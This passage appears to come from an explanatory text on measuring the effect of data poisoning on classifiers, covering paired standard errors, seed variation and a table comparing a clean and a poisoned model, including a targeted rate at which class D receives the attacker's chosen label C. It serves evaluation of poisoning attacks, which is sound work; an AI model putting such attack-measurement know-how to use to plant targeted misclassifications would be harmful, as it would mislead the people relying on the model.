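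Repeated attempts on the same images are not independent observations. The main experiments by Huang and colleagues made 60 attempts per pair of classes, using ten images in each of six networks. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If each image gave the same result in all six networks, there would effectively be only ten observations, and the standard error would be 15.8 points. The true value is somewhere between the two. Alparslan deals with this kind of dependence by averaging the results within each dataset and running the statistical tests on the 30 averages.

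Testing both models on the same points removes the differences that would arise if one test set happened to be easier than the other. Let *b* be the number of new errors and *c* the number of repaired errors, so that accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*)/*N*. The standard error of this fall is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*] / *N*

In the running example, *b* is 48 and *c* is 24, again assuming no individual test points moved against the overall change. The standard error is 0.85 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points for the fall in accuracy. If the evaluator had found the same accuracies using two separate test sets of 1,000 points, the standard error would be 1.27 percentage points, and the interval would run from −0.1 to 4.9, which includes zero.

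The same calculation for the 80 members of D gives an interval of about 49 to 71 percentage points for the increase in the share assigned to C. The targeted damage is therefore clear from only 80 test examples, while the fall in accuracy is barely distinguishable from zero with 1,000.

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared several methods of stabilizing predictions on shared test points, using three different splits into training and test data. Churn depended on which examples were in the test set, but for any given method and dataset, the measured change in churn differed by at most 3.9 points between splits.

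These intervals apply only to the two models the evaluator trained. If clean accuracy varies by two or three percentage points between seeds, a fall of 2.4 points could still be due to the seed, however large the test set is. The evaluator should train several clean and several poisoned models, test them all on the same examples, and compare the average difference with the variation between runs.

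### The running example in one table

The table below uses one clean and one poisoned model. The global rate is the share of correct predictions lost, and the "Change" column is the targeted rate minus the clean baseline.

| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 90.0% | −2.4 points | How often is the model right on this mix of inputs? |
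| Macro-F1 | 0.846 | 0.714 | −0.132 | How well does the model classify when every class has equal weight? |
| Recall of A | 98% | 98% | 0 points | How many members of A does the model recognize? |
| Recall of B | 96% | 96% | 0 points | How many members of B does the model recognize? |
| Recall of C | 75% | 95% | +20 points | How many members of C does the model recognize? |
| Recall of D | 70% | 10% | −60 points | How many members of D does the model recognize? |
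| Global rate | 0% | 5.2% | +5.2 points | How many of the clean model's correct predictions are now wrong? |
| Targeted rate, D to C | 30% | 90% | +60 points | How much more often does a member of D receive the label the attacker wants? |
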